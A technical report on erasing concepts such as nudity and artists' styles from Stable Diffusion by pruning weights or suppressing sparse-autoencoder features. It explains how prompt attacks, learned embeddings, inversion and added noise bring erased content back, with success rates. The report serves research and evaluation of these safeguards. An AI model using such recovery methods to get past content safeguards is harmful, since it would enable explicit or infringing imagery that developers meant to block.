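# Erasing concepts from image generators by pruning neurons or suppressing sparse features

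## How a diffusion model makes an image, and what erasing a concept means

Text-to-image diffusion models are neural networks that turn a written description into a picture by starting from random noise and removing it in steps. Developers train them on billions of captioned images scraped from the web, and the models can reproduce much of what those images contain, including the styles of living painters, the faces of real people and pornography. Concept erasure means changing a trained image generator so that it no longer produces a chosen style, object, person or kind of content. Developers could instead remove the unwanted images from the training data and retrain the model, but that is expensive and, as Weng, Liao and colleagues note in *M-ErasureBench* (2025), often lowers image quality.

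Most erasure methods change how the model responds to words. A smaller group works deeper in the network, deleting weights that respond to the concept or suppressing internal features that represent it. Researchers expect this to keep the concept out of the image whatever the input. To judge whether it does, we need to know what the inputs are and where each one enters the network. Stable Diffusion 1.x, a family of openly released models from 2022, is a good example because erasure researchers have tested their methods on it since the first papers.

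### From noise to picture

Given a prompt such as "a harbour in the style of Van Gogh", Stable Diffusion does most of its work on a compressed version of the picture and converts it to pixels only at the end. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues described the method behind the system in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021). They first trained an encoder that compresses a picture into a small grid of numbers, called the latent, and a decoder that turns the latent back into a picture. According to CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card*, the encoder shrinks each side by a factor of eight and keeps four numbers per grid position. A colour picture of 512 by 512 pixels, which takes 786,432 numbers, becomes a grid of 64 by 64 by 4, or 16,384 numbers.

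To train the denoising network, the developers take the latent $z_0$ of a real picture and mix it with Gaussian noise $\epsilon$:

$$z_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\, z_0 + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

Here $t$ is the noise level, and $\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 (almost all picture) to nearly 0 (almost all noise) as $t$ rises. The network $\epsilon_\theta$ takes the noisy latent $z_t$, the level $t$ and an encoding $c$ of the caption, and predicts the noise $\epsilon$. Training reduces the squared error of this prediction, $\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c)\|^2$. This objective has no term for concepts, and the network learns to encode Van Gogh's brushwork only because doing so reduces the error on noisy copies of his paintings.

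Generation reverses this process. The program samples a latent $z_T$ of pure noise, the network predicts the noise in it, and the program removes part of that noise. The prediction and removal repeat, commonly for about 50 steps. The decoder then turns the final latent into the image of the harbour.

The denoising network is called a U-Net because it processes the grid at coarser and coarser resolutions and then returns to full resolution. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) gives its size as about 860 million parameters, against 123 million for the text encoder. The U-Net alternates convolutional blocks with transformer blocks, and each transformer block contains three layers that matter later in this report. *ConceptPrune* (Chavhan, Li and Hospedales, 2024), the first work to erase concepts by pruning, lists them in this order: self-attention, cross-attention,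 feed-forward. A layer's activation is the vector of numbers it computes at one image position and one denoising step.

Self-attention lets each position in the image draw on the others, which keeps a mast attached to its hull. Cross-attention brings in the text. Stable Diffusion's text encoder, a fixed network named CLIP that other researchers had trained to match images with captions, turns the prompt into a sequence of vectors $\tau(y)$. Each cross-attention layer then computes

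$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt d}\right)V,\qquad Q = W_Q\,\varphi(z_t),\quad K = W_K\,\tau(y),\quad V = W_V\,\tau(y)$$

where $\varphi(z_t)$ holds the current activations of the image and $d$ is a scaling constant. The queries $Q$ come from the image, the keys $K$ and values $V$ from the words. A position whose query matches the key for "Gogh" receives more of the value for "Gogh". The text encoder and these layers together make up the text mapping, the part of the model that links words to visual content.

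The feed-forward layer handles each position separately. It multiplies the activation by one matrix, passes the result through a nonlinear gate and multiplies by a second matrix. Stable Diffusion 1.5 has 16 such layers. The feed-forward and self-attention layers do not take the text as a direct input, but after the first cross-attention layer, the activations they receive depend on the prompt.

One complication matters a good deal for erasure. At each step the U-Net normally runs twice on the same latent, once with the prompt and once with an empty one. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, proposed combining the two predictions as

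$$\tilde\epsilon = (1+w)\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c) - w\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\varnothing)$$

with $\varnothing$ for the missing condition. Many authors quote the strength as $\gamma = 1+w$. With $\gamma = 0$ the prompt has no effect, as *Understanding Diffusion Models* (2022) explains, with $\gamma = 1$ one gets the plain prompted prediction, and larger values also push the result away from the text-free one. The example code from CompVis sets 7.5, that is, seven and a half times the prompted prediction minus six and a half times the text-free one. To train the text-free branch, the developers blanked the caption in 10% of training examples for versions 1.3 and 1.4.

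The model uses the same weights for the prompted and text-free predictions, so zeroing a feed-forward weight alters both. An edit aimed at the words "Van Gogh" is meant to alter only the prompted prediction. If it makes that prediction equal to the text-free one, guidance has no difference to amplify.

### Running the process backwards

The original recipe for sampling adds a little fresh random noise at every step, so the same starting latent can lead to quite different pictures. Song, Meng and Ermon (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, showed that one can leave the fresh noise out without retraining the model. Their sampler, DDIM, updates the latent by

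$$z_{t-1} = \sqrt{\alpha_{t-1}}\left(\frac{z_t - \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\hat\epsilon}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}\right) + \sqrt{1-\alpha_{t-1}}\,\hat\epsilon$$

where $\hat\epsilon$ is the network's prediction at $z_t$. The bracket is the network's current estimate of the clean latent. The last term puts predicted noise back in, at the slightly lower level that the next step expects. No chance enters after the start, so for given weights and a given prompt the starting noise fixes the picture. Song and colleagues also found that one starting latent gives much the same image in 20 steps as in 1,000, apart from fine detail. Much of the content, then, already lies in the noise.

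A deterministic path can in principle be retraced. Inversion starts with a finished image and works back, one noise level at a time, to a starting noise from which the model would regenerate that image. Each step's formula needs the model's prediction at $z_t$, the latent that the step is meant to compute. Inversion therefore usually uses the prediction at the neighbouring, cleaner latent, which is nearly right when the steps are small. Song and colleagues inverted and regenerated test images from CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny photographs in ten classes. The mean squared error per pixel value was 0.014 with 10 steps, 0.0009 with 100 and 0.0001 with 500. People who edit photographs with diffusion models routinely use inversion to get a starting point that already contains the picture they want to change.

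### Where a concept can enter

Van Gogh's style can get into the harbour picture in several ways. It usually comes from the prompt, which passes through the text encoder and then the cross-attention layers.

Textual Inversion personalises a generator by learning a new embedding vector for a placeholder word while the model stays frozen. Prompts containing that word then reproduce what a few reference pictures show. The vector need not correspond to any phrase in the language, but it still affects the image through cross-attention, using the same key and value matrices as the rest of the prompt.

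The starting noise can carry traces of an image before any text enters the model. For example, someone can invert a Van Gogh painting to get such a starting latent, then generate from it with an empty prompt.

A reference image, called an image prompt, can also condition the model, either alongside text or in place of it. Plain Stable Diffusion 1.x has no input for image prompts, so developers add one. The editing system in *AnyEdit* (2024) uses a common design. It places a second cross-attention layer next to each text cross-attention layer, computes the second layer's keys and values from the reference image, and adds the two layers' outputs. The text's key and value matrices aren't used to compute the image's keys and values, so editing those matrices leaves the image's keys and values unchanged.

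All four routes run through the U-Net's feed-forward and self-attention layers, so changing those layers might keep a concept erased where changing the text mapping would not.

### What the common methods change

Erasing a concept means removing it from what the model can generate while leaving everything else intact. The common approach changes what the model generates in response to a prompt. Gandikota and colleagues introduced an early and much-copied version, ESD, in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2023). They fine-tune a copy of the model against the frozen original. When the copy is given the concept's name, it has to match the original's prediction with the guidance reversed, so that it steers away from the concept. For nudity, the training prompt was the single word "nudity". The ESD-x variant tunes only the cross-attention layers, and ESD-u tunes all the others. *Beautiful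 Images, Toxic Words* (2025) describes ESD-u as suited to content that appears whether or not the prompt asks for it. That is a reasonable account of its purpose, but although ESD-u leaves the cross-attention layers unchanged, its training signal still depends on the concept's name. Researchers also disagree about whether erasing nudity requires ESD-u. *Safeguard Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Human Feedback Inversion* (2024) argues that it does not, and suggests that reversed guidance may be a poor training target for such a prevalent concept.

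UCE, from *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (2023), dispenses with training. It replaces each key and value matrix $W^o$ in cross-attention with a new matrix $W$ that minimises

$$\sum_i \|W c_i - W^o c_i^*\|^2 + \sum_j \|W c_j - W^o c_j\|^2$$

plus a term that, in the account given by *Empty SPACE* (2026), helps preservation and guarantees that the equation has a solution. The $c_i$ are text encodings of the concepts to erase, the $c_i^*$ are substitutes, and the $c_j$ are concepts to keep. One matrix inversion gives the answer. Afterwards "Van Gogh" delivers roughly the keys and values that the substitute used to deliver, while every feed-forward weight stays exactly as it was. The method scales well by the standards of 2023: its developers first noticed a change in the quality of styles on neither list after erasing 300 artists.

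### How testers score an erasure

For objects and styles, testers mostly rely on a classifier. Suppose a method erases "church" from a model that can draw ten kinds of object. The tester generates images for all ten and has the classifier label them. Accuracy should fall towards zero for the erased class and stay the same for the other nine. For nudity, testers use a detector. In the ESD experiments, the generator produced 4,703 images from I2P, a public set of prompts that tend to yield inappropriate images. The NudeNet detector counted the exposed body parts in them, and the score was the change in that count relative to the original model.

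A low nudity count can hide damage, since an image too degraded to show anything recognisable also contains no nudity. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) therefore separately counts outputs in which no recognisable person remains. For ESD, these made up 4.0% to 7.6% of outputs, depending on the set of prompts.

FID, the Fréchet inception distance, is one of two further measures of general quality. It compares two sets of images. An image-recognition network turns every image into a feature vector, and FID measures how far apart the two sets of vectors are in mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$: $\|\mu_1-\mu_2\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\big)$. Lower is better, but the value depends heavily on the reference set. Rombach and colleagues compared their output with 30,000 real photographs from COCO,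 a standard collection of captioned pictures, and got 12.63 for their guided model. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* compares each edited model with the unedited one and reports 4.91 for ESD. Because the reference sets differ, the lower figure doesn't mean that ESD is the better model.

CLIP similarity is the cosine between CLIP's encoding of an image and its encoding of the prompt, so it measures how well the image fits the prompt. Chavhan and colleagues want low similarity on prompts that name an erased painter and high similarity on unrelated COCO captions.

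The attack success rate applies when somebody is trying to bring the concept back. It is the share of attempts in which a classifier finds the erased concept in the output. The oldest attempts of this kind are prompt attacks, which look for wording that gets past the edit. Three of them recur in the literature:

- UnlearnDiffAtk assumes access to the erased model itself and optimises a prompt against it.
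- Ring-A-Bell needs no access to the erased model, and builds its prompts from the difference between text encodings with and without the concept.
- MMA-Diffusion searches for prompts that avoid the forbidden words but whose encoding stays close to that of a forbidden prompt.

Weng and colleagues measured how much a prompt's wording affects whether an erased concept reappears. They erased the ten CIFAR-10 classes from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and counted how often an object detector found the erased class in images made from plain prompts, such as "A photo of" followed by the class name, and from Ring-A-Bell's versions of the same prompts. Receler, the third erasure method they tried, includes adversarial prompts in its training.

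| Model | Plain prompts | Ring-A-Bell prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 96.1% | 95.0% |
| ESD | 26.5% | 66.7% |
| UCE | 18.5% | 36.9% |
| Receler | 15.0% | 14.8% |

A model that has really lost a concept should not recover it when the request is worded differently. *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2023) brought erased concepts back with learned embeddings, which cast doubt on erasures that pass ordinary prompts. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in *TINA* that the usual methods cut the link between words and images but leave the visual knowledge in the weights, where an input other than text may still reach it.

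## What makes an erasure independent of the conditioning

If the usual edits leave the visual knowledge in the weights, as Xiang and colleagues argue, the natural remedy is to change the layers that form the image. *ConceptPrune* zeroes individual weights in the feed-forward layers of Stable Diffusion's U-Net. *SAeUron* (Cywiński and Deja, 2025) leaves the weights unchanged and inserts a sparse autoencoder (SAE) between two blocks of the U-Net. An SAE is a small network trained to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each dictionary entry is a feature, with its own direction and a strength that varies by activation. To erase a concept, *SAeUron* gives that concept's features a negative strength and passes the rebuilt activation to the next block.

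Researchers expect pruning neurons or suppressing sparse features to erase a concept independently of the conditioning, the input that steers generation. "Independently of the conditioning" can describe how developers found the neurons or features, how the change operates, or what the model can still draw afterwards. A method can be independent in one of these senses without the others.

### Three meanings of independence

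*Prompt-free location* means that the developers found the weights or features to change without using prompts. For example, they could add noise to photographs of churches, run the model on them with an empty prompt and record which features respond. Both methods here use prompts instead. Chavhan and colleagues run the model on pairs such as "a cat in Van Gogh style" and "a cat", and pick weights that matter more when the painter's name is present. They fix the random seed so that both runs start from the same noise and differ only in their words. Cywiński and Deja train their SAEs on activations from 81,600 prompts, keeping only those from the prompted prediction. They then choose features that respond more strongly to prompts with the concept than to prompts without it.

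A change to the network has *uniform action* if the altered part computes a fixed function $f'(h,t)$ of the image activation $h$ that reaches it and the noise level $t$, without taking the conditioning $c as an input. At a given noise level, it then does the same thing to the same activation, whether a prompt, a learned embedding or an inverted painting produced it.

Both methods have this property by design. ConceptPrune's zeros stay in place at every denoising step, in both the prompted and the text-free prediction. SAeUron's SAE also processes both predictions, although it was trained on only one of them. It changes a feature only where its activation exceeds its average on a validation set, so a picture that barely activates the feature changes very little. This condition depends only on the activation, so the same rule applies to both predictions.

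People want erasure to achieve *lasting absence*, meaning that the concept stays out of the image whatever the prompt, reference image or starting noise. Taken literally, this standard is too strict, because a starting latent or a reference image can itself supply much of the picture. A workable version requires the edited model to produce the concept no more often than a model that never learned it, given the same inputs. Developers rarely have such a model for comparison, since erasure is meant to avoid the expense of training one.

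Neither method has yet been shown to remove a concept permanently. Chavhan and colleagues call ConceptPrune's removal permanent and suggest that developers could distribute pruned models without worrying that someone will strip out the safeguard. Cywiński and Deja credit SAeUron's robustness to its filtering of internal activations. The recovery tests in both papers use only prompts, and one prompt attack, UnlearnDiffAtk, still brought nudity back in 64.8% of attempts against ConceptPrune.

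### From uniform action to lasting absence

Uniform action does not by itself keep anything out of the picture. Zeroing a weight that has nothing to do with churches is perfectly uniform and erases no churches. To get from there to lasting absence, one needs three further premises:

- *Coverage*: every input passes through the altered layer.
- *Sharing*: the units that developers found with prompts also carry the concept when something else evokes it.
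- *No rebuilding*: the rest of the network cannot produce the concept without those units.

Coverage has the best support because it follows largely from the architecture. Each denoising step runs the whole U-Net, including the block where SAeUron operates, regardless of the input.

Information can bypass a layer even when every input passes through it. A transformer block adds the output of its feed-forward layer to the activation that the layer received, so the original activation also carries forward. The U-Net also has skip connections, which copy activations from early blocks straight to late ones. SAeUron alters a 16 by 16 grid of activations, and the skip connections bring in more detailed grids from the early blocks after that point. ConceptPrune is less exposed to this problem because it prunes weights in all 16 feed-forward layers. The altered layers also have only a few steps left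 to act if the model receives a nearly finished latent in which the church is already visible.

One could test coverage by holding the altered layer's output at the values it has for a picture without a church and seeing whether a church still appears. If it does, the concept is reaching the image by another path, and coverage is false.

The U-Net draws every picture with the same weights, so it seems unlikely that training produced separate machinery for churches that come from words and churches that come from photographs. Cywiński and Deja provide some evidence that the same features serve both. They took feature strengths from the text-free prediction and tried to identify the object in the picture by comparing them with the five most similar examples. An average of 1.9 selected features per object was enough for high accuracy at most denoising steps. The text encoding of the object's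 name plays no part in that prediction, so the features must respond to something in the latent. But a prompt had steered that latent from the first step, so the result doesn't show what happens when no prompt ever mentioned the object.

ConceptPrune's erasure may depend on the conditioning because, for most concepts, it pools the weights it identifies over roughly the first ten of 50 steps. The latent is still mostly noise then, and the clearest difference between the paired runs may be the text information that cross-attention has just added. A weight selected at that stage might relay the words "Van Gogh" and have little to do with brushwork already in the latent. SAeUron's weak point is its dictionary, since Cywiński and Deja found that erasure was less accurate for concepts absent from the SAE's training data. Activations from a photograph may also differ from that data, and the SAE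 might then represent a church with features that nobody selected.

Sharing is best tested in the unedited model. If an inverted photograph and an empty prompt make that model draw a church, but the selected units respond no more than they do for a similar photograph without a church, then sharing is false. Getting a church from the edited model would not prove sharing false, because the units might have carried the concept and the rest of the network might have compensated for their loss.

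The no-rebuilding premise rules out that possibility. The argument for the premise is that concepts seem highly localised. Chavhan and colleagues estimate that the weights they remove make up less than 3% of the matrices they prune and perhaps 0.12% of the whole model. If removing so few weights makes Van Gogh's style disappear, the style may seem to have been stored in them.

This inference is weaker than it looks, because a few weights may be necessary for the usual route from a prompt to a style while many others still encode what the style looks like. Cywiński and Deja's classifier test hints at such redundancy, because as many randomly picked features as the method had selected also identified the object well above chance. SAeUron also adds the SAE's reconstruction error back unchanged to protect image quality. Since an SAE never reconstructs an activation perfectly, anything about the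 church that the dictionary failed to capture stays in the activation.

To refute the premise, one would have to show that the units carry the concept in the original model, that the concept still appears in the edited model's output while those units are silent, and that the input supplies less of the concept than the output contains. The last condition is hard to meet. In *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) made UCE-edited models draw cats again by adding directions taken from the original model's activations, but they cautioned that those directions themselves carry information about cats.

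### Three borderline methods

UCE's erasure depends entirely on the conditioning, even though its change to the weights is permanent. The new key and value matrices are in place for every input, but they multiply the text encoding $\tau(y)$, and uniform action requires a function of the image activation. When an inverted painting supplies the style and the prompt is empty, the matrices receive only the encoding of an empty string, which contains nothing about Van Gogh to redirect.

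ESD-u is harder to classify. It fine-tunes layers that process image activations whatever their source, so it acts uniformly. But its training signal is built on the concept's name, and fine-tuning can satisfy that signal by changing how the layers respond to the traces a prompt leaves in the activations. Nothing in the training penalises a church that comes from a photograph. Because ESD-u selects no units, the question of sharing becomes whether a change learned on activations produced by the word "church" generalises to activations that contain a church for some other reason. The question also applies to ConceptPrune, but to a lesser degree, because a zeroed weight contributes nothing under any input, whereas a fine-tuned layer can learn to treat different activations differently.

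SAEs in the text encoder are easy to confuse with SAeUron, because they too act on features in activations. The activations in question belong to the words. Kim and Ghadiyaram (2025), in *Concept Steerers*, trained an SAE with 3,072 features on the tenth of the twelve layers in Stable Diffusion 1.4's text encoder. To remove nudity they encode a short list of words for it, $x_C$, and add the result with a negative weight $\lambda$ to the embedding $x$ of whatever prompt the user has typed:

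$$x_{\text{steered}} = x + W_{\text{dec}}\big(\lambda \cdot \mathrm{ENC}(x_C)\big)$$

Here ENC gives the feature strengths and $W_{\text{dec}}$ turns them back into a vector. The method works well against adversarial prompts. On four collections that the SAE had not seen in training, among them Ring-A-Bell and MMA-Diffusion, the average attack success rate fell from 87.05% for the unedited model to 4.28%. On I2P the rate fell from 17.8% to 0.36%, which is less impressive because the SAE was trained on the I2P prompts. The method adds 0.14 seconds per image. Kim and Ghadiyaram chose the text encoder partly because many image generators share a handful of text encoders, so one SAE can serve several models.

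The added vector is the same for every prompt, but the erasure still depends on the conditioning, because the vector acts only through cross-attention and leaves the U-Net as capable of drawing nudes as before. It might help when the unwanted content lies in the starting noise, since it would push the image away from nudity much as a negative prompt does. Kim and Ghadiyaram acknowledge that their method manipulates only the text encoder's representations and does not use the visual information elsewhere in the model.

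*Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing* (Tian, Nan and colleagues, 2025) introduces a more selective method, Interpret-then-Deactivate. It collects the features that respond most strongly to the tokens of a concept's name, excludes any that also respond to a list of concepts to keep, and scales down the rest. For example, "nudity" and "person" share features for the human body, and scaling those down would damage ordinary portraits. A gate then uses the distance between the SAE's reconstruction and the original embedding to detect whether the prompt contains a target concept. If it does not, the original embedding passes through unchanged.

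The gate makes erasure very precise. After Tian and colleagues erased 50 celebrities at once, a face classifier recognised none of them but still recognised 100 other celebrities in 89.12% of images, the same rate as for the unedited model. UnlearnDiffAtk recovered nudity in 12.61% of attempts on their model, compared with 79.58% for UCE. But the gate switches the change on or off according to the prompt, so the erasure is far from uniform across prompts.

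Tian and colleagues work on the text because generation repeats the U-Net's computation dozens of times, so a small change inside it can degrade the whole image. They also hold that the text embedding mostly determines what an image shows, and that erasing a concept there is "sufficient to prevent" its appearance. This may well be true when people can only type prompts. It is not true in general, because in the formula they cite for a denoising step, the network's prediction depends on the noisy latent as well as the text embedding. Coverage is therefore false for both methods when the concept enters through the latent.

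### Avoidance and removal

*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) classifies erasures by what happens to the model's knowledge rather than by where the change acts. In *guidance-based avoidance*, the edit redirects the prompt's guidance, but the model can still generate the concept if something else leads it there. In *destruction-based removal*, the prompt still guides the model toward the concept, but images of the concept have become unlikely, so the model generates something nearby instead. A model that has truly removed dogs should retain no trace of them under any circumstances. Ordinary outputs don't distinguish the two cases, because both kinds of model produce a coherent picture of something else when prompted with "image of a dog".

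Lu and colleagues therefore tested models with several kinds of probe. Some search for an input that brings the concept back, using Textual Inversion or UnlearnDiffAtk. Others supply visual context, such as an image with a missing region or a half-denoised latent from the original model. A third group leaves the prompt unchanged and adds extra noise at each denoising step, so that generation can leave the path set by the edit. Finally, the researchers tracked how the images the model generates from the concept's name change as the edit gets stronger.

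They erased ten objects and three painting styles from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with seven methods. Besides UCE and the two versions of ESD, these included:

- gradient ascent, which reverses the ordinary training objective on images of the concept;
- Task Vector, which fine-tunes a copy of the model to draw the concept better and then moves the original weights in the opposite direction;
- STEREO, which searches for adversarial prompts and fine-tunes against them;
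- RECE, which repeats a closed-form edit on embeddings that could regenerate the concept.

The table gives the percentage of images in which a classifier recognised the erased concept. The last column gives the same classifier's accuracy on concepts the method was meant to leave alone.

| Method | Plain prompts | Textual Inversion | UnlearnDiffAtk | Extra noise | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
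| UCE | 4.4 | 71.2 | 26.8 | 21.9 | 75.0 |
| ESD-x | 3.6 | 65.9 | 21.0 | 30.7 | 71.3 |
| ESD-u | 1.0 | 31.8 | 16.6 | 27.7 | 70.4 |
| RECE | 4.0 | 58.2 | 7.2 | 13.0 | 71.7 |
| Task Vector | 2.2 | 6.2 | 10.3 | 11.0 | 60.4 |
| STEREO | 0.0 | 6.3 | 3.7 | 1.1 | 52.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 0.6 | 6.5 | 2.7 | 52.2 |

The methods differ little under plain prompts but sharply under Textual Inversion. Lu and colleagues classify UCE and both versions of ESD as avoidance, and gradient ascent as removal. Task Vector and STEREO mostly resemble gradient ascent in this table, but Lu and colleagues stress that the division is not absolute and that some methods fall into different categories under different kinds of probe.

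By changing the layers outside cross-attention, ESD-u roughly halved recovery through a learned embedding compared with ESD-x. With extra noise the two were almost level, and UCE, which leaves all those layers untouched, did slightly better than either. So acting uniformly gave ESD-u no clear advantage on the one probe in the table that leaves the text unchanged. The comparison is rough, because Lu and colleagues generated 24 images per prompt for the noise probe and kept the one that CLIP rated closest to the concept. Even so, an ordinary random sampler was enough to bring the concept back in 13.0% of images for ESD-u, 20.4% for ESD-x and 16.9% for UCE.

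Lu and colleagues also sketch a proof that if a model retains some trace of an erased concept, added noise gives the concept a strictly positive chance of returning. This is a very weak conclusion, since Gaussian noise can in principle push a latent anywhere. It does show why one should define lasting absence by comparing rates rather than requiring a rate of zero.

UnlearnDiffAtk recovered erased concepts from RECE in only 7.2% of cases, but Textual Inversion recovered them in 58.2%. A method can thus resist optimised prompts and still fail against another input that enters through the same text mapping. This limits the evidence that ConceptPrune and SAeUron are robust, because that evidence comes from attacks with prompts. Lu and colleagues tested seven methods, but neither of these two.

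Gradient ascent and STEREO resist recovery best, but the last column shows that they also do the most damage to unrelated concepts. Part of their resistance may come from that damage, because a model that draws everything badly will also draw the erased concept badly. The probe that follows the edit as it grows stronger gives some evidence on this. Under gradient ascent and Task Vector, the images moved steadily away from the concept and settled on a consistent replacement. Under ESD, they became varied and resembled what the model draws without a prompt. These results would fit if gradient ascent and Task Vector had made the concept unlikely while ESD had switched off the guidance, although Lu and colleagues note that avoidance can also produce a consistent replacement.

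If the developers' claims about both methods were fully true, ConceptPrune would count as removal, but the SAEs in the text encoder would still count as avoidance because they don't change what the U-Net can draw. When Chavhan and colleagues used ConceptPrune to erase the English Springer, a few related dog breeds also disappeared. This fits removal, which Lu and colleagues found tends to affect neighbouring concepts more than avoidance does.

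SAeUron doesn't fit either category well. If its claim held, the model and the SAE together would pass every test for whether the concept had been removed. But the model's weights would still contain the concept, and anyone who could detach the SAE would recover the original generator. At best, SAeUron could guarantee that the concept stays absent only against people who can choose the inputs but cannot alter the program that runs the model.

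## Concept neurons and how they are pruned

Chavhan and colleagues published ConceptPrune in May 2024. The method scores the U-Net's weights and zeroes some of them, without any training. Because the change is in the weights themselves, nobody can detach the safeguard the way they could detach SAeUron's autoencoder.

The idea comes from research on language models, which found feed-forward neurons whose activity tracks a particular task and showed that disturbing them hurt performance on that task. Chavhan and colleagues looked for counterparts in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and named them skilled neurons. Each skilled neuron is a single weight connecting one unit to one of the layer's outputs, so pruning it leaves the unit's other connections intact. This differs from the usual meaning of "neuron", which is a unit that combines many inputs into one number.

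### From paired prompts to a mask

For the activation $z$ at one image position, the two matrices of a feed-forward layer act as follows:

$$h = \sigma(W_1 z), \qquad z' = W_2 h$$

Here $\sigma$ is the nonlinear gate, and each entry $h_j$ is the output of one hidden unit. ConceptPrune prunes only $W_2$, where the weight $W_2[i,j]$ sets how much unit $j$ contributes to the $i$-th number in the layer's output.

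The paired prompts for Van Gogh name subjects such as a cat, a dog, a mouse and a bear, with and without his style. For nudity, the first prompt adds "naked" to "a photo of a person". For an object, the reference prompt names only a setting, as in "a parachute in a garden" and "a garden". The lists are short, with a dozen settings for most objects and nine for churches and garbage trucks. Because the reference prompt for an object names only the setting, the comparison may also pick up weights that help draw anything in the foreground. When the target is a breed of dog, "a dog in a garden" would be a closer reference.

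The developer records $h$ in every feed-forward layer as the model denoises both prompts of each pair from the same starting noise. At each step, the developer computes the norm of unit $j$'s values across all the concept prompts and image positions, $n^*_j = \sqrt{\sum h_j^2}$, and computes $n_j$ the same way for the reference prompts. Because the values are squared, positions where the unit responds strongly influence the norm most.

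To score the weights, Chavhan and colleagues borrowed Wanda, which Mingjie Sun and colleagues had designed for compressing large language models. The Wanda score multiplies the size of a weight by the norm of the unit that feeds it:

$$S^*_{ij} = |W_2[i,j]|\; n^*_j, \qquad S_{ij} = |W_2[i,j]|\; n_j$$

A weight's effect depends on the size of its input as well as its own size, so the pruning score accounts for both. Compressing a model usually means deleting the lowest-scoring weights in each row, whereas ConceptPrune deletes the highest-scoring ones.

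At a given denoising step, a weight counts as skilled if it meets two conditions:

- its score with the concept, $S^*_{ij}$, is among the top $k$% in its row;
- $S^*_{ij}$ is greater than $S_{ij}$, its score without the concept.

The first condition selects weights that matter for drawing a cat in Van Gogh's style, but many of these also help to draw the cat. The second keeps only those that score higher when the prompt includes the painter's name. Ranking weights within rows spreads the pruning across outputs, since each row computes one output number and can lose at most $k$% of its weights per step. Chavhan and colleagues set $k$ to 2% for styles and objects and to 1% for nudity.

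The developer repeats the selection over the first ten of 50 steps, or nine for nudity, and permanently prunes every weight that qualified at any of them. Ten steps were enough to remove a style while keeping the objects. Chavhan and colleagues suggest that this is because the model determines style and objects early and adds fine detail later. At 2% per step, ten steps could remove up to 20% of $W_2$, but the measured share was between 1% and 3%, so either mostly the same weights qualify at each step or the second condition excludes most of the candidates.

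### A row of three weights

Suppose one row of $W_2$ has only three weights and the cut keeps the top two as candidates.

| | First weight | Second weight | Third weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Norm with the concept | 2 | 6 | 1 |
| Norm without it | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Score with the concept | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Score without it | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

The first and second weights score highest on prompts with the concept, so ConceptPrune rules out pruning the third. The first weight scores 1.0 with or without the concept, so it stays in the model. The second weight's score rises from 0.2 without the concept to 1.2 with it, so ConceptPrune sets that weight to zero, even though it is the smallest of the three. Ordinary Wanda compression on the same concept prompts would have deleted the third weight instead.

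The weight's size cancels from both sides of the second condition, leaving $n^*_j > n_j$, which depends only on the hidden unit. The weight's size therefore affects only whether the connection meets the cutoff for its row.

The condition sets no minimum difference between the two scores. If the first unit's norm with the concept were 2.01 instead of 2, its weight would score 1.005 against 1.0, and ConceptPrune would prune it too. A difference this small in any one of the ten steps is enough, so some of the pruned weights may have little to do with the concept.

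Pruning can also remove too little. A unit may respond only to Van Gogh's style, yet keep every connection outside the top 2% of its row. The layer still computes that unit's response and passes some of it on. Experiments are needed to show whether the rest of the network can rebuild the style from the part that is passed on.

As a control on the selection, Chavhan and colleagues pruned the weights that scored higher without the painter's name. In their sample pictures, the object disappeared while Van Gogh's style remained. The second condition therefore seems to separate style from object, though a few pictures can't show how cleanly.

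### Erasure under prompts in 2024

Nudity was the most widely tested concept. On the 4,703 prompts of I2P, the detector found nudity in 796 of the original model's images and 47 of the pruned model's, a reduction of 94.1%, compared with 88% for ESD and 85.6% for UCE. On adversarial prompts that other researchers had prepared in advance, pruning cut nude images by 95.6% for MMA-Diffusion's set and 85.2% for Ring-A-Bell's.

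UnlearnDiffAtk is a harder test because it optimises each prompt against the pruned model itself. The table gives its attack success rate. For Van Gogh, an attack succeeded if a painting-style classifier ranked his style first or, by a looser criterion, among its top three predictions.

| Erased concept | ConceptPrune | ESD | UCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 64.8% | 76.1% | 93.2% |
| Van Gogh, first guess | 2.0% | 32.0% | 94.0% |
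| Van Gogh, top three | 24.0% | 76.0% | 100.0% |
| Parachute | 34.0% | 54.0% | 43.0% |
| Church | 22.2% | 60.0% | 68.0% |
| Tench (a fish) | 10.4% | 36.0% | 22.0% |
| Garbage truck | 0.0% | 24.0% | 38.0% |

ConceptPrune has the lowest attack success rate in every row of the table. But for nudity, the attack still succeeded in nearly two thirds of attempts, either through weights that the paired prompts had not identified or because the network compensated for the pruned ones. This may be partly because ConceptPrune pruned the smallest share of weights for nudity, 1% in each row of the weight matrices.

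The figure looks better when compared with the result for Stable Diffusion 2, whose developers filtered explicit images out of the training data. UnlearnDiffAtk still succeeded against that model in 73.8% of attempts. ConceptPrune therefore seems to meet the workable standard for lasting absence, but the comparison is weak evidence because filters miss images and version 2 differs from version 1.5 in more than its training data.

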